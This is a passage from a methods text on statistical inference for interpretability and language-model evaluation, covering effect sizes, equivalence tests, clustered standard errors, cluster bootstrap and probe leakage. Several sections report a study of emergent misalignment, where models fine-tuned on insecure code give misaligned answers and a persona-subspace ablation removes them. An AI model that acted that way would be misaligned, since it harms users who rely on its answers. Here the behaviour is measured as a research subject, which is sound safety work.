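| Clusters with a positive difference | 69.3% (52 of 75) |
| Correlation between conditions | 0.9876 |
| Paired d | 0.502 |
| Unpaired d | 0.0803 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.0752 |
| Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | 834,945 |

The raw difference looks enormous only because a "unit step" changes billions of parameters by one unit each. The difference is about 7% of the level that the two conditions share. By Cohen's benchmarks, the paired d is medium and the unpaired d is well below small. The formula above accounts for the gap, since 0.0803/√(2 × 0.0124) is 0.51. Questions differ greatly in how easily any training moves their margin, and pairing removes that variation. The paired value measures how consistent the difference is across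 questions, while the unpaired value compares the difference with the spread between questions. Both values fit Nadaf's summary that the effect is consistent rather than large, but a paper that reported only "d = 0.5" would mislead most readers.

Cliff's delta has the same ambiguity. Nadaf states in the appendix that paired designs use a paired form of delta. Subtracting the share of negative paired differences from the share of positive ones would give 0.387, but the reported value is 0.0752, which appears to come from comparing all values in one condition with all values in the other.

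For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Here the 75 differences have a standard deviation of 2,582,442, so the standard error is 298,195. The observed effect is about 1.5 times the smallest detectable difference. Reporting the smallest detectable difference adds little to the confidence interval when a result is positive, but it is important when a study finds no effect.

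None of these figures shows that the difference affects behaviour. After fine-tuning, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2.25% to 5.25% of the time, depending on the seed, and those trained on the educational version did so 6% to 8% of the time. The first step on harmless chat data also raised the margin more than the first step on insecure code did, so only the comparison between the two framings of the same code is relevant to intent.

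Nadaf required a statistic that could be negative or positive, that differed between questions, and whose scale was both reachable and self-diagnosing. Taking the signs of the training gradient and reporting what share of their squared length falls inside a subspace linked to misalignment would fail all three requirements. That share can't be negative, so it couldn't show training moving away from misalignment. Its denominator is just the number of parameters, and it hardly varies when gradients from related texts have a large common part. A difference of a few percent can then produce a d in the high single digits, and a threshold such as "twice the chance level" may be impossible to reach. Researchers can run a simulation before the experiment to check whether a threshold is reachable. To make a scale self-diagnosing, they can include reference conditions with known answers. In Nadaf's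 study, a random direction scored almost zero, as it should, and training directly on the misaligned answers scored far above every other condition. Nadaf reports effect sizes but doesn't use them to decide any conclusion.

Appendix H of the study uses the prompt cluster, not the single answer, as the unit of inference because in one set of judged answers, 5,200 generations came from only eight questions. Counting rows instead narrows the interval and, contrary to the appendix, also moves the estimate slightly, because the clusters differ in size. In another contrast, the estimate is −1,636,160 over rows and −1,593,247 over clusters.

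The study also has an effect whose sign depends on the measure. Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four domains at once and compared it with a merger of four models trained on one domain each. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did. The difference on the full margin was −9.2 nats, because joint training raised the log-probability of aligned answers even more. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the primary outcome before the run and reports both measures.

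### Making a null result informative

A p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that to call an effect negligible, researchers must state and justify a smallest effect size of interest, Δ, before they see the data. An equivalence test then runs two one-sided tests, one against effects of +Δ or more and the other against effects of −Δ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject their null hypotheses exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. A minimum-effect test instead checks whether the effect exceeds Δ.

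In the invented experiment, suppose the smallest fall that matters is 0.10 nats, which cuts a probability by about a tenth. Ablating a second head produces an average fall of 0.02 nats across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so ablating the head could have no effect or one large enough to matter. With twenty runs and the same average and spread, the interval would be −0.02 to 0.06, and the experimenters could say that any average effect is smaller than 0.10. They couldn't have reached that conclusion by adding prompts to the original five runs.

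*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) follows this logic when it compares linear probes with more flexible ones. It averages over seeds within each model, treats its ten models as the observations, and requires the 90% interval to lie within ±0.03.

Some studies calculate the margin from the data instead. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has over 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to differ significantly from chance, so it reports the tightest margin that its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does something similar but calls the results exclusion bounds, because nobody decided beforehand that effects of that size were unimportant. One of its estimates is 0.214 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.059 to 0.368. The data rule out effects of 0.344 or more, but they also rule out zero. The paper calls a result inconclusive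 where the bound is as wide as 0.427.

The unit of analysis can change the result of an equivalence test. Nadaf tried to remove a model's misalignment while preserving its ability to write villains, and set an equivalence band of ±0.4 standard deviations for the difference between the two losses. The interval computed over 195 rows was −0.334 to 0.139, which is inside the band. When the interval was computed over 75 prompt clusters instead, it extended outside the band, and Nadaf withdrew the claim of equivalence.

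An effect can also be reliably different from zero and still too small to matter. Nadaf decided in advance to count the benefit of joint over separate training as substantial only if it reached about 47 nats. The estimated benefit was 12.6 nats, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0, which excludes zero but is far below 47. Nadaf still did not declare the two equivalent, because the single-domain models had only one training seed each.

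Discrete outcomes can make two conditions look equivalent when they aren't. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a weak intervention left one model's text unchanged in 2,975 of 2,988 cases, because the model always chose its most probable token and the intervention rarely changed which token that was. The paper attributes an interval of [0, 0] on such data to coarse measurement and doesn't count it as evidence of no effect.

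### Do large effects need inference?

Many interpretability papers report striking effects without error bars, and there is a serious argument for this. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn point out that people who saw cells through a microscope didn't need a significance test to believe in them. They call this the signal of structure, meaning a pattern too complex for noise or the instrument to have produced. They also argue that careful error bars are of little use if the metric doesn't track the property of interest. In their own work on learned features, one method looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features.

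The argument holds only if the structure does not come from somewhere else, as it does in some saliency maps, which are supposed to show what a network attends to but mostly reproduce the outlines of the input image. The argument also comes with a warning that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a point estimate without an interval makes it hard to tell a stable effect from sampling noise, especially if researchers check results as they come in or steer the test towards suspected failures. Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid no matter how often researchers check the data. These intervals apply to a bounded score averaged over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

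Some effects are so large that a p-value adds almost nothing to the evidence that they exist, and for these Olah and Jermyn are right. In Nadaf's main experiment, removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across all 83 questions, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. But the size of the effect doesn't show what the intervention removed. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on, and Nadaf says the data can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character.

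Finding no misaligned answers on 83 questions does not show that the rate is zero on other questions. The study's bootstrap gives an interval of [0, 0] because resampling zeros can only produce zeros. If the questions were a random sample from a larger set, up to 3.5% of that set could still yield a misaligned answer, according to an exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence. All three training seeds also started from the same pretrained model, so even a large effect might not carry over to other models.

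## How many independent observations does a set of prompts contain?

A thousand prompts built from templates can contain fewer than a thousand independent observations, depending on how many prompts share each template and how similar their effects are. The calculations below treat the trained network as fixed, so they apply only to claims about that one model.

### The design effect

Write the fall in log-probability on prompt i from template t as

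y_ti = μ + a_t + e_ti.

Here μ is the average over all templates of this kind, a_t is how far template t's own average lies from μ, and e_ti is whatever is particular to the prompt. If a_t has variance τ² and e_ti has variance σ_e², and the two are independent, a single fall has variance σ² = τ² + σ_e². The intraclass correlation is

ρ = τ²/σ²,

the share of the variance that lies between templates. It is also the correlation between two prompts from the same template. They have only a_t in common, so their covariance is τ².

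Now average n falls from G templates with m prompts each. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ², and since each prompt has m − 1 companions from its template, there are n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect. For 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates, with ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The average is about as precise as one from 1,000/10.8, or 93, independent prompts, and its standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. Generating more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the effective number of observations, Gm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], approaches G/ρ as m grows. With 20 templates and this ρ, that limit is 100.

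| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective observations | Ceiling, G/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 40.8 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 20.8 | 96 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 | 500 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 | 833 | 2,500 |

Even with a low ρ, clustering is a problem if m is large. In the invented experiment, each template has 1,000 prompts per run, so a ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of 11.

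When templates have equal numbers of prompts, experimenters can estimate ρ by first estimating τ², which they do by subtracting the within-template variance divided by m from the variance of the template averages. With twenty templates, a true ρ of 0.2 and normally distributed effects, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.06, so estimates of the design effect could easily range from 5 to 16. The design effect formula is therefore most useful for planning. Once they have data, experimenters can compute the standard error directly from the clusters.

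### Clustered standard errors

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brings the social scientists' formula for this to language-model evaluations. With s_ic the score on question i in cluster c and s̄ the overall mean,

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)],

where SE is the naive standard error. The triple sum adds up the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If companions tend to deviate in the same direction, it is positive and the standard error grows. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that the sum matches, in expectation, what the model with a_t and e_ti implies. But the formula doesn't need every cluster to have the same internal correlation, and it works with clusters of unequal size.

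Suppose four templates with two prompts each give falls of (0.9, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2). The mean is 0.5 and the naive standard error is 0.089. Within the four templates, the deviations from the mean sum to 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The square root of the sum of these totals squared, divided by the eight prompts, is 0.112. This calculation is a shorter form of Miller's formula. The result is still slightly too small because it lacks the correction for estimating a mean from few clusters. Multiplying by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of templates, gives 0.129. This is also the ordinary standard error of the four template averages, so with equal-sized clusters the procedure amounts to averaging within each template first.

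Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each maths problem in ten languages. The last column below gives ρ, calculated from the design-effect formula using the average cluster size, so it is only approximate for the two reading tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied ρ |
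|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

All three are behavioural evaluations, which score a model's answers without measuring or changing its activations. The algebra also applies to patching effects, since it requires only a number and a cluster label for each row, independent clusters and finite variance. The ratios don't carry over, because a patching effect is a difference between two runs on the same prompt, and anything about a template that shifts both runs equally cancels out. Templates can differ greatly in difficulty and still have a low ρ for the effect of an ablation, or be equally difficult and have a high one, so experimenters have to compute ρ from the effects themselves.

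Accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 school maths problems into templates and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It found that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and computed uncertainty over templates. Only eight showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing 20 models. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounts for part of the remaining difference. The other 12 models may still do slightly worse on the variants, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. But agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered versions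 of the same 100 problems.

### The cluster bootstrap

The clustered formula applies to a mean. For a median, a share or a ratio of means, resampling is easier:

1. List the G clusters.
2. Draw G of them with replacement. A template drawn twice contributes all its prompts twice, and one that isn't drawn contributes nothing.
3. Recompute the result on the new data from the beginning, including any normalisation.
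4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times and form the interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

The bootstrap redraws whole templates and leaves the prompts within each one unchanged. The variation among template averages already includes the noise from using a limited number of prompts, so resampling prompts as well would count that noise twice. Długosz and colleagues redrew whole templates 2,000 times, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides the method in a Python library. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions.

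### When there are few clusters

With five templates, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different sets, and the resulting interval is too narrow. It extends about 1.75 standard errors on either side of the mean, whereas a t interval extends 2.78. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a finite-sample correction for grouped questions, citing simulations by Jackson in which this method did better than bootstrapping.

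The simplest remedy is to treat each template's average as one observation, as with the five training runs earlier, and use the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier falls to 2.26 for ten templates and 2.09 for twenty. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that this distribution holds only under very strong assumptions and can be unreliable when clusters are few or very different from one another. It offers the wild cluster bootstrap as an alternative.

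To test whether a mean is zero, the wild bootstrap keeps every cluster and multiplies all the values in each one by the same random sign, +1 or −1. It then recomputes the t statistic and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the t statistic is at least as large, in absolute value, as the one from the original data. According to *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023), the method fails if the cluster totals have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. That is unlikely with equal numbers of prompts per template, but it could happen with natural text in which a few huge sources dominate.

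A permutation test of signs starts from one estimate per cluster. *On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (2021) describes it for regressions. If the true effect is zero and the estimates are distributed symmetrically around it, each estimate was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Suppose six templates have average falls of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to these six magnitudes, and four of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 0.45, so p = 4/64 = 0.06. A t test on the same six numbers gives a smaller p-value, 0.02, because it assumes normality. For a simple mean with equal-sized clusters, the wild bootstrap and the permutation test give the same answer if both use every sign pattern.

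With five templates, the lowest two-sided p-value the sign test can produce is 2/32, or 0.0625, so it can't reach the 5% level however large the effect is. The test also requires independent clusters that can each supply an estimate. If the estimate is the difference between two name orders and some templates have only one order, *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) suggests merging clusters until each can supply the difference. None of these methods is a substitute for writing more templates.

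### Templates and names are both samples

Statisticians call a factor fixed if its values are the only ones of interest, and random if they are a sample from a larger set. In 1973 Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test a few words or sentences, treat them as fixed, and draw conclusions about language in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same problem in social psychology, where studies seldom account for the sampling of their stimuli.

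In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) compare two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper: a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", or it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, but the usual analysis supports only the first. Of 100 experiments they sampled, 63 used multiple stimuli in a way that clearly called for generalising to others. When they reanalysed real datasets with stimuli as a random factor, the standard test statistics turned out to have been inflated by 50% to 200% in most of them. In their simulations, the inflation increased with more participants and decreased with more stimuli, because adding participants doesn't average out the peculiarities of the stimuli.

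Names in a prompt are stimuli too. They are crossed with templates, because any name can go in any template. If each of G templates and each of H names appears equally often in n prompts, the variance of the mean is

τ_template²/G + τ_name²/H + σ_e²/n.

Suppose templates account for 20% of the variance, the repeated name for 5% and everything else for 75%. With 20 templates, 100 names and 1,000 prompts, the effective number of observations is 89. With ten names instead of 100, it is 63. Adding more prompts with the same templates and names reduces only the sampling error that comes from everything else.

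A mixed-effects model estimates these variances from the data. In R notation, the model for the falls is `fall ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | name)`. If the data instead contain separate scores for the intact and ablated runs, a single intercept per template captures only how difficult the template is. The model also needs a random slope, which lets the effect of ablation differ between templates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses crossed random factors for the language model, the training language and the evaluation language. Its initial model included random slopes, but they were removed because the fit did not converge, a common problem when a factor has few values.

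### How many templates do researchers use?

The invented experiment uses a real task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the widely used prompt generator and found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task in GPT-2 small. Their generator has 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first, and draws from 100 first names. The public dataset *mecha_ioi*, made from the same templates, lists all 30 versions.

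Wang and colleagues averaged the model's performance over 100,000 prompts. If the 15 templates were independent and ρ were 0.2, those prompts would be equivalent to at most 75 independent prompts for a claim about sentences of this kind. But the templates aren't very independent. Two of them differ only in whether "had a long argument" ends the sentence, and another two only in whether the giver hands over "it" or names the object again. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts only seven base templates in the dataset. A cautious analyst would put near-duplicates in the same cluster, even though this leaves so few clusters that the analysis needs the methods from the subsection before last.

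Later datasets differ in how they divide templates and names. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, has 43 IOI templates but divides them into four groups, so its 10,000 training prompts come from only about eleven templates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses two templates for training and one for testing. Its test set has new names, objects and places, so it strictly tests whether a result extends to those, but its single template provides only one observation on wording. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) splits 60,000 prompts by pairs of names, so no pair appears in both training and validation. This tests whether a result extends to new pairs, but not whether it extends to new templates.

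The choice of names also affects the result. The LessWrong post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 small on all of the roughly nine million prompts that one name order allows. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 1.3% of them, and the failures were concentrated in prompts where the repeated name was Lisa. Running every combination removes sampling error for these lists and templates, but the lists are still a sample of English names. The same experiment without Lisa would have found a noticeably lower failure rate.

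### Paraphrases, translations and corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* makes five paraphrases of each prompt in its eleven tasks, and fifteen for IOI. Paraphrases show whether a result depends on the exact wording, but they keep the original's content, so each original and its paraphrases form one cluster. Clusters have to be independent of each other, so if the originals came from templates, all the prompts derived from the same template form one cluster.

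Translations work in the same way, except that language is a crossed factor. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 problems, each written in ten languages, so a claim about languages in general has only ten observations. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced IOI circuits in four languages and found that the distance between two languages' circuits correlates with their syntactic distance at 0.83, a result they call suggestive. The correlation is over six pairs of languages, and each language appears in three of them, so there are fewer than six independent observations.

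A clean prompt and its corrupted version are one observation, since the patching effect is computed from both. If several corrupted versions share a clean prompt, the experimenters should average their effects into one observation. Wang and colleagues' ablations also make prompts dependent, though less obviously, because they replace a head's output with its average over prompts from the same template. Any error in that average affects every prompt from the template, which is another reason to cluster by template.

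### Repeated generations

When a model samples its answers at random, the score on one prompt varies from one generation to the next. Let x_i be the expected score on prompt i and σ_i² the variance of a single generation around it. With K generations for each of n independent prompts, the variance of the mean is

[Var(x) + E(σ_i²)/K]/n.

More generations shrink only the second term, so they help little once E(σ_i²)/K is small compared with Var(x). In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the probability x of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E(σ_i²), the average of x(1 − x), is 1/6. Compared with one generation, two cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of generations can cut it by more than two thirds.

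If adding a new prompt is no harder than running another generation, one generation per prompt is best. For a fixed total of N = nK generations, the variance is [K·Var(x) + E(σ_i²)]/N, which is lowest at K = 1. In the same example, 1,000 prompts with one generation each give half the variance of 250 prompts with four each. Repeated generations are worthwhile when prompts are scarce or when the claim concerns particular prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens taking one generation per prompt to the fixed-effect fallacy, because a difference between two prompts may then be only sampling noise. That criticism is correct for comparisons between particular prompts but doesn't apply to an average over many.

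The K generations from one prompt belong to one cluster, as do the tokens inside each generation. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its likeliest token, removes the random variation between generations but doesn't necessarily make the average more precise. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, it rounds every probability to 0 or 1 and triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. It is better to read the probability of the right answer directly, which gives the prompt's expected score x_i without sampling noise. Most patching experiments already do this, so repeating one on the same prompt would return the same number.

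### Pairing conditions on the same prompt

Suppose experimenters compare the intact model with the ablated one, and scores in both conditions have standard deviation s. With n separate prompts for each condition, the difference between the averages has variance 2s²/n. If both conditions use the same n prompts and their scores correlate at r, the differences have standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)), as in the formula for the paired d, so their average has variance 2s²(1 − r)/n. Usually r is positive, because a prompt's difficulty affects both scores. Pairing halves the variance at r = 0.5 and cuts it by 90% at r = 0.9, the same reduction as using ten times as many prompts without pairing.

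The analysis must account for the pairing to get this benefit. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. In a mixed model with a random intercept for subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, close to that of an unpaired analysis. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, nearly the same as in a paired test.

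Pairing doesn't remove clustering. If ablation hurts performance more on some templates than on others, the paired differences within a template still resemble one another, so analyzing them requires the clustered formula or the cluster bootstrap, just as analyzing raw scores does.

### Prompt families

So far a_t has represented only differences between templates' averages. Franco and colleagues offer evidence that templates can also differ in mechanism. They used the 15 IOI wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination (3,000 total), and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. To trace a circuit, they worked backwards from the output, identifying which signals from earlier components made each attention head attend where it did. They measured the distance between two circuits as one minus the Jaccard index, which is the size of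 the overlap divided by the size of the union, and grouped similar circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families according to which name came first, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families grouped by wording. One GPT-2 head that copies the right name to the output takes part in both families, but the signals that determine where it attends are very different in each. When the right name comes second, the model appears to mark it as the second item of a pair. This can't work when the right name comes first, so the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

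The descriptions of these signals come from a language model, so they are less certain than the grouping. The families separate more clearly when the comparison includes the directions through which components communicate, not just which components take part, so the evidence that the families use different signals is stronger than the evidence that they use different heads.

For GPT-2, an average over both name orders mixes two mechanisms. Two names can come in only two orders, so order is a fixed factor, and the experimenters can report a separate effect for each order while treating the wordings as the sample. For Pythia, the mechanism varies with the wording, and fifteen wordings is a small sample. Gemma-2 2B is harder because its families cut across both wording and name order. Prompts from different templates may share a mechanism, and a standard error clustered by template would miss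 that dependence.

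## Can tokens, attention heads or features serve as the sample?

A single 500-token prompt, run once through a model with 1,000 attention heads, yields half a million head outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can add activations for tens of thousands of features at every token. These values depend on one another, so they are not a large sample of independent observations. Tokens in one response share a context, heads in one layer read the same residual stream, and an SAE learns all its features together.

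### Tokens from the same response

In 2025 a neuroscientist working on interpretability recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, while it answered 50 exam questions. Each token supplied one vector, for more than 10,000 in total. The researcher then trained a logistic regression to predict which response each vector came from. On tokens held out of training, it was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The accuracy was so high that the researcher suspected a bug, but a random forest still reached 65%. Each token's vector evidently contains information that helps identify its response.

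Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how far such resemblance extends. They scaled activations φ to have mean zero and average squared length 1, and defined the autocorrelation at lag τ as

c(τ) = E[φ_{T−τ} · φ_T],

the average dot product of two activations τ tokens apart. In five language models, the sum of c(τ) over lags increased roughly steadily with depth. At long lags the autocorrelation levelled off above zero, because every token shares a component with the rest of its sequence.

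This matters for anyone who averages over tokens. If c depends only on the lag, the average of T activations has expected squared length

(1/T) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − τ/T) c(τ)], summing over τ from 1 to T − 1.

The bracket plays the role of the design effect. Suppose T is 500 and c halves with every token of distance. The bracket is then about 3, so the 500 tokens are worth about 167 independent ones. If c is instead 0.1 at every lag, the bracket is 50.9 and the tokens are worth about ten. A weak correlation that never fades therefore reduces the effective number of tokens much more than a strong one that fades quickly. Keeping only every tenth token doesn't remove the constant correlation, and it lowers the effective number slightly, from 9.8 to 8.5.

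The autocorrelation of a particular measurement, such as the effect of ablating a head at each token, may be higher or lower than that of the whole activation. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that autocorrelation depends on position in the text as well as on lag, so a single correction factor won't fit every stretch of a document. The paper also found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. Part of that is expected from the number of dimensions alone, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture a quarter of the variance, and the paper plots a baseline for comparison.

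SAE features inherit this dependence, although, as Lubana and colleagues show, the SAE training objective treats tokens as independent. Features tend to fire in runs of consecutive tokens, and Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the typical run gets longer with depth until roughly the last quarter of the network. A feature that is active on 100 tokens in ten runs provides closer to ten observations than to 100. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction continues even after a run ends, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

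### Probes that recognise the response

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. If they assign tokens to folds at random, nearly every response has tokens in both the training and test sets.

Suppose the probe should predict, from a single token, whether the model's final answer will be correct. All tokens in a response have the same label, so a probe that can recognise the response can predict the label from that alone. The 50-response experiment shows that responses are easy to recognise. Such a probe could score very well without having learned anything about correctness that applies to new responses.

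Grouped cross-validation fixes this by putting all tokens from a response in the same fold. If the model gave several responses to each question, the tokens should be grouped by question instead. Grouping corrects the evaluation but doesn't change the training, so a probe may still use capacity to fit the quirks of individual responses. The neuroscientist behind the 50-response experiment once solved this training problem by keeping a single data point from each response.

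Even with grouped folds, the standard error still has to be clustered by response. If a probe is right on 70% of tokens from 50 responses, and gets each response entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points however many tokens there are.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports how leakage affected his own published results. He trained probes to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. In the first version of the paper, he split the data by row, although each pair of replies had produced two rows. One probe read the difference between the replies, and its two rows per pair were exact negatives of each other. By construction, this probe gives a negated input the opposite score, so once it had fitted one row, it also got the other right. Its accuracy was 84.5% with the split by row and 61.5% when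 Kirin split by pair.

His other probe scored each reply separately and got 21.75% right, well below the 50% expected by chance. For 74% of test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation before it and the opposite label. The probe had learned to associate the conversation with that label, so it got the test reply wrong. When he kept both replies in each pair on the same side of the split, it scored 54.9%. In the first version, Kirin treated the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but he has since withdrawn that claim. He now recommends splitting by whatever generates the rows and checking that none of those units appears on both sides.

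*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same reversal. A probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244 when each example's two versions were split at random between the training and test sets, and 0.56 when both versions stayed in the same set. The best layer reached about 0.88, so a researcher who used the leaky scores from the random split to choose a layer could easily have chosen badly.

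Leakage doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect corrupted reasoning, once with ordinary folds and once with all variants of each problem in the same fold. The two methods gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other on all five models. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. Detection was nearly perfect with both methods, so leakage could have raised the scores only slightly. Since researchers can't know in advance whether leakage will matter, it makes sense to group the folds and report the ordinary score only as a comparison.

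Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the whole procedure in *The Confidence Manifold*. They probed 11 language models for whether an answer is correct, using 817 questions that each come with right and wrong answers, and kept all the answers to a question in the same fold. They fitted all preprocessing on the training folds, because scaling the data with test rows included also leaks test information. To check whether choosing the best layer had inflated the scores, they also ran nested cross-validation, which makes that choice inside the training folds. The difference in score was 0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another.

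Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Grouping by question therefore supports a claim about more questions of the same kind, while a claim about correctness in general requires grouping by dataset.

A common safeguard is to shuffle the labels and check that the probe falls to chance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which keeps 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents in document-level folds, runs this check and gets about 0.5, which is chance. But shuffling labels row by row can't detect the leak described above. It gives tokens from the same response different labels, so recognising the response no longer helps the probe, and even a badly leaking evaluation falls to chance. Shuffling labels between whole responses does detect the leak, because a probe that recognises responses will still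 score well on the shuffled labels with ordinary folds but not with grouped folds.

Chance may also be the wrong baseline. *Confidently Wrong* trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and the probe still reached 0.625. The paper attributes this to surface features of the text. That pilot grouped its folds by question rather than by document, so some of the 0.625 could also come from leakage between questions about the same document.

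### Twenty correlations instead of one

Averaging within each response is harder when the quantity of interest is a correlation. The same neuroscientist's group had 20 responses in which a model reasoned step by step, and built two matrices for each response to see whether they agreed. One matrix recorded how strongly each sentence influenced each other sentence, measured by changes in the model's logits. The other recorded the same relation as judged from the text.

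Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements. Pooling the elements of all the matrices would give one correlation with over 100,000 apparent degrees of freedom and a very small p-value. But a matrix with 40,000 elements describes only 200 sentences, all from one response. Each sentence affects a whole row and a whole column.

Suppose that the matrices were positively related in 11 responses and negatively related in nine, with 10,000 elements per response. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. Pooling the elements treats the same result as 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, about 45 standard errors from an even split. Pooling also produces a positive correlation when both matrices have higher values in the same responses, even if they are unrelated within every response.

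The group instead computed one correlation per response, and reported the average and the number that were positive, 18 out of 20. A sign test gives p = 0.0004, the probability that 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly. The evidence is still strong, and it now concerns responses, which the group wanted to generalise about.

### Overlapping subsamples

Subsampling can make a dataset look larger without adding data. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) studied how activations change during fine-tuning. Persistent homology treats activations as a cloud of points and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. Each cloud had 250 points, one per prompt. To see how much the results depended on the prompts, the researchers drew 64 random subsamples of 160 points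 from each cloud.

Two such subsamples share about 102 points on average. For a simple mean, the correlation between two subsamples is 160/250, or 0.64, so the design effect for 64 of them is 1 + 63 × 0.64 = 41.3. The 64 subsamples therefore carry about as much information as 1.55 independent ones, or 248 prompts, which is almost exactly the original 250. Topological summaries are more complicated than means, but they are computed from the same points. Malhotra and colleagues found that treating the subsamples as independent greatly inflated significance, so they averaged all 64 into one value for each combination of model, training objective, prompt set, layer and checkpoint. Overlapping windows of text create the same problem, because neighbouring windows share many tokens.

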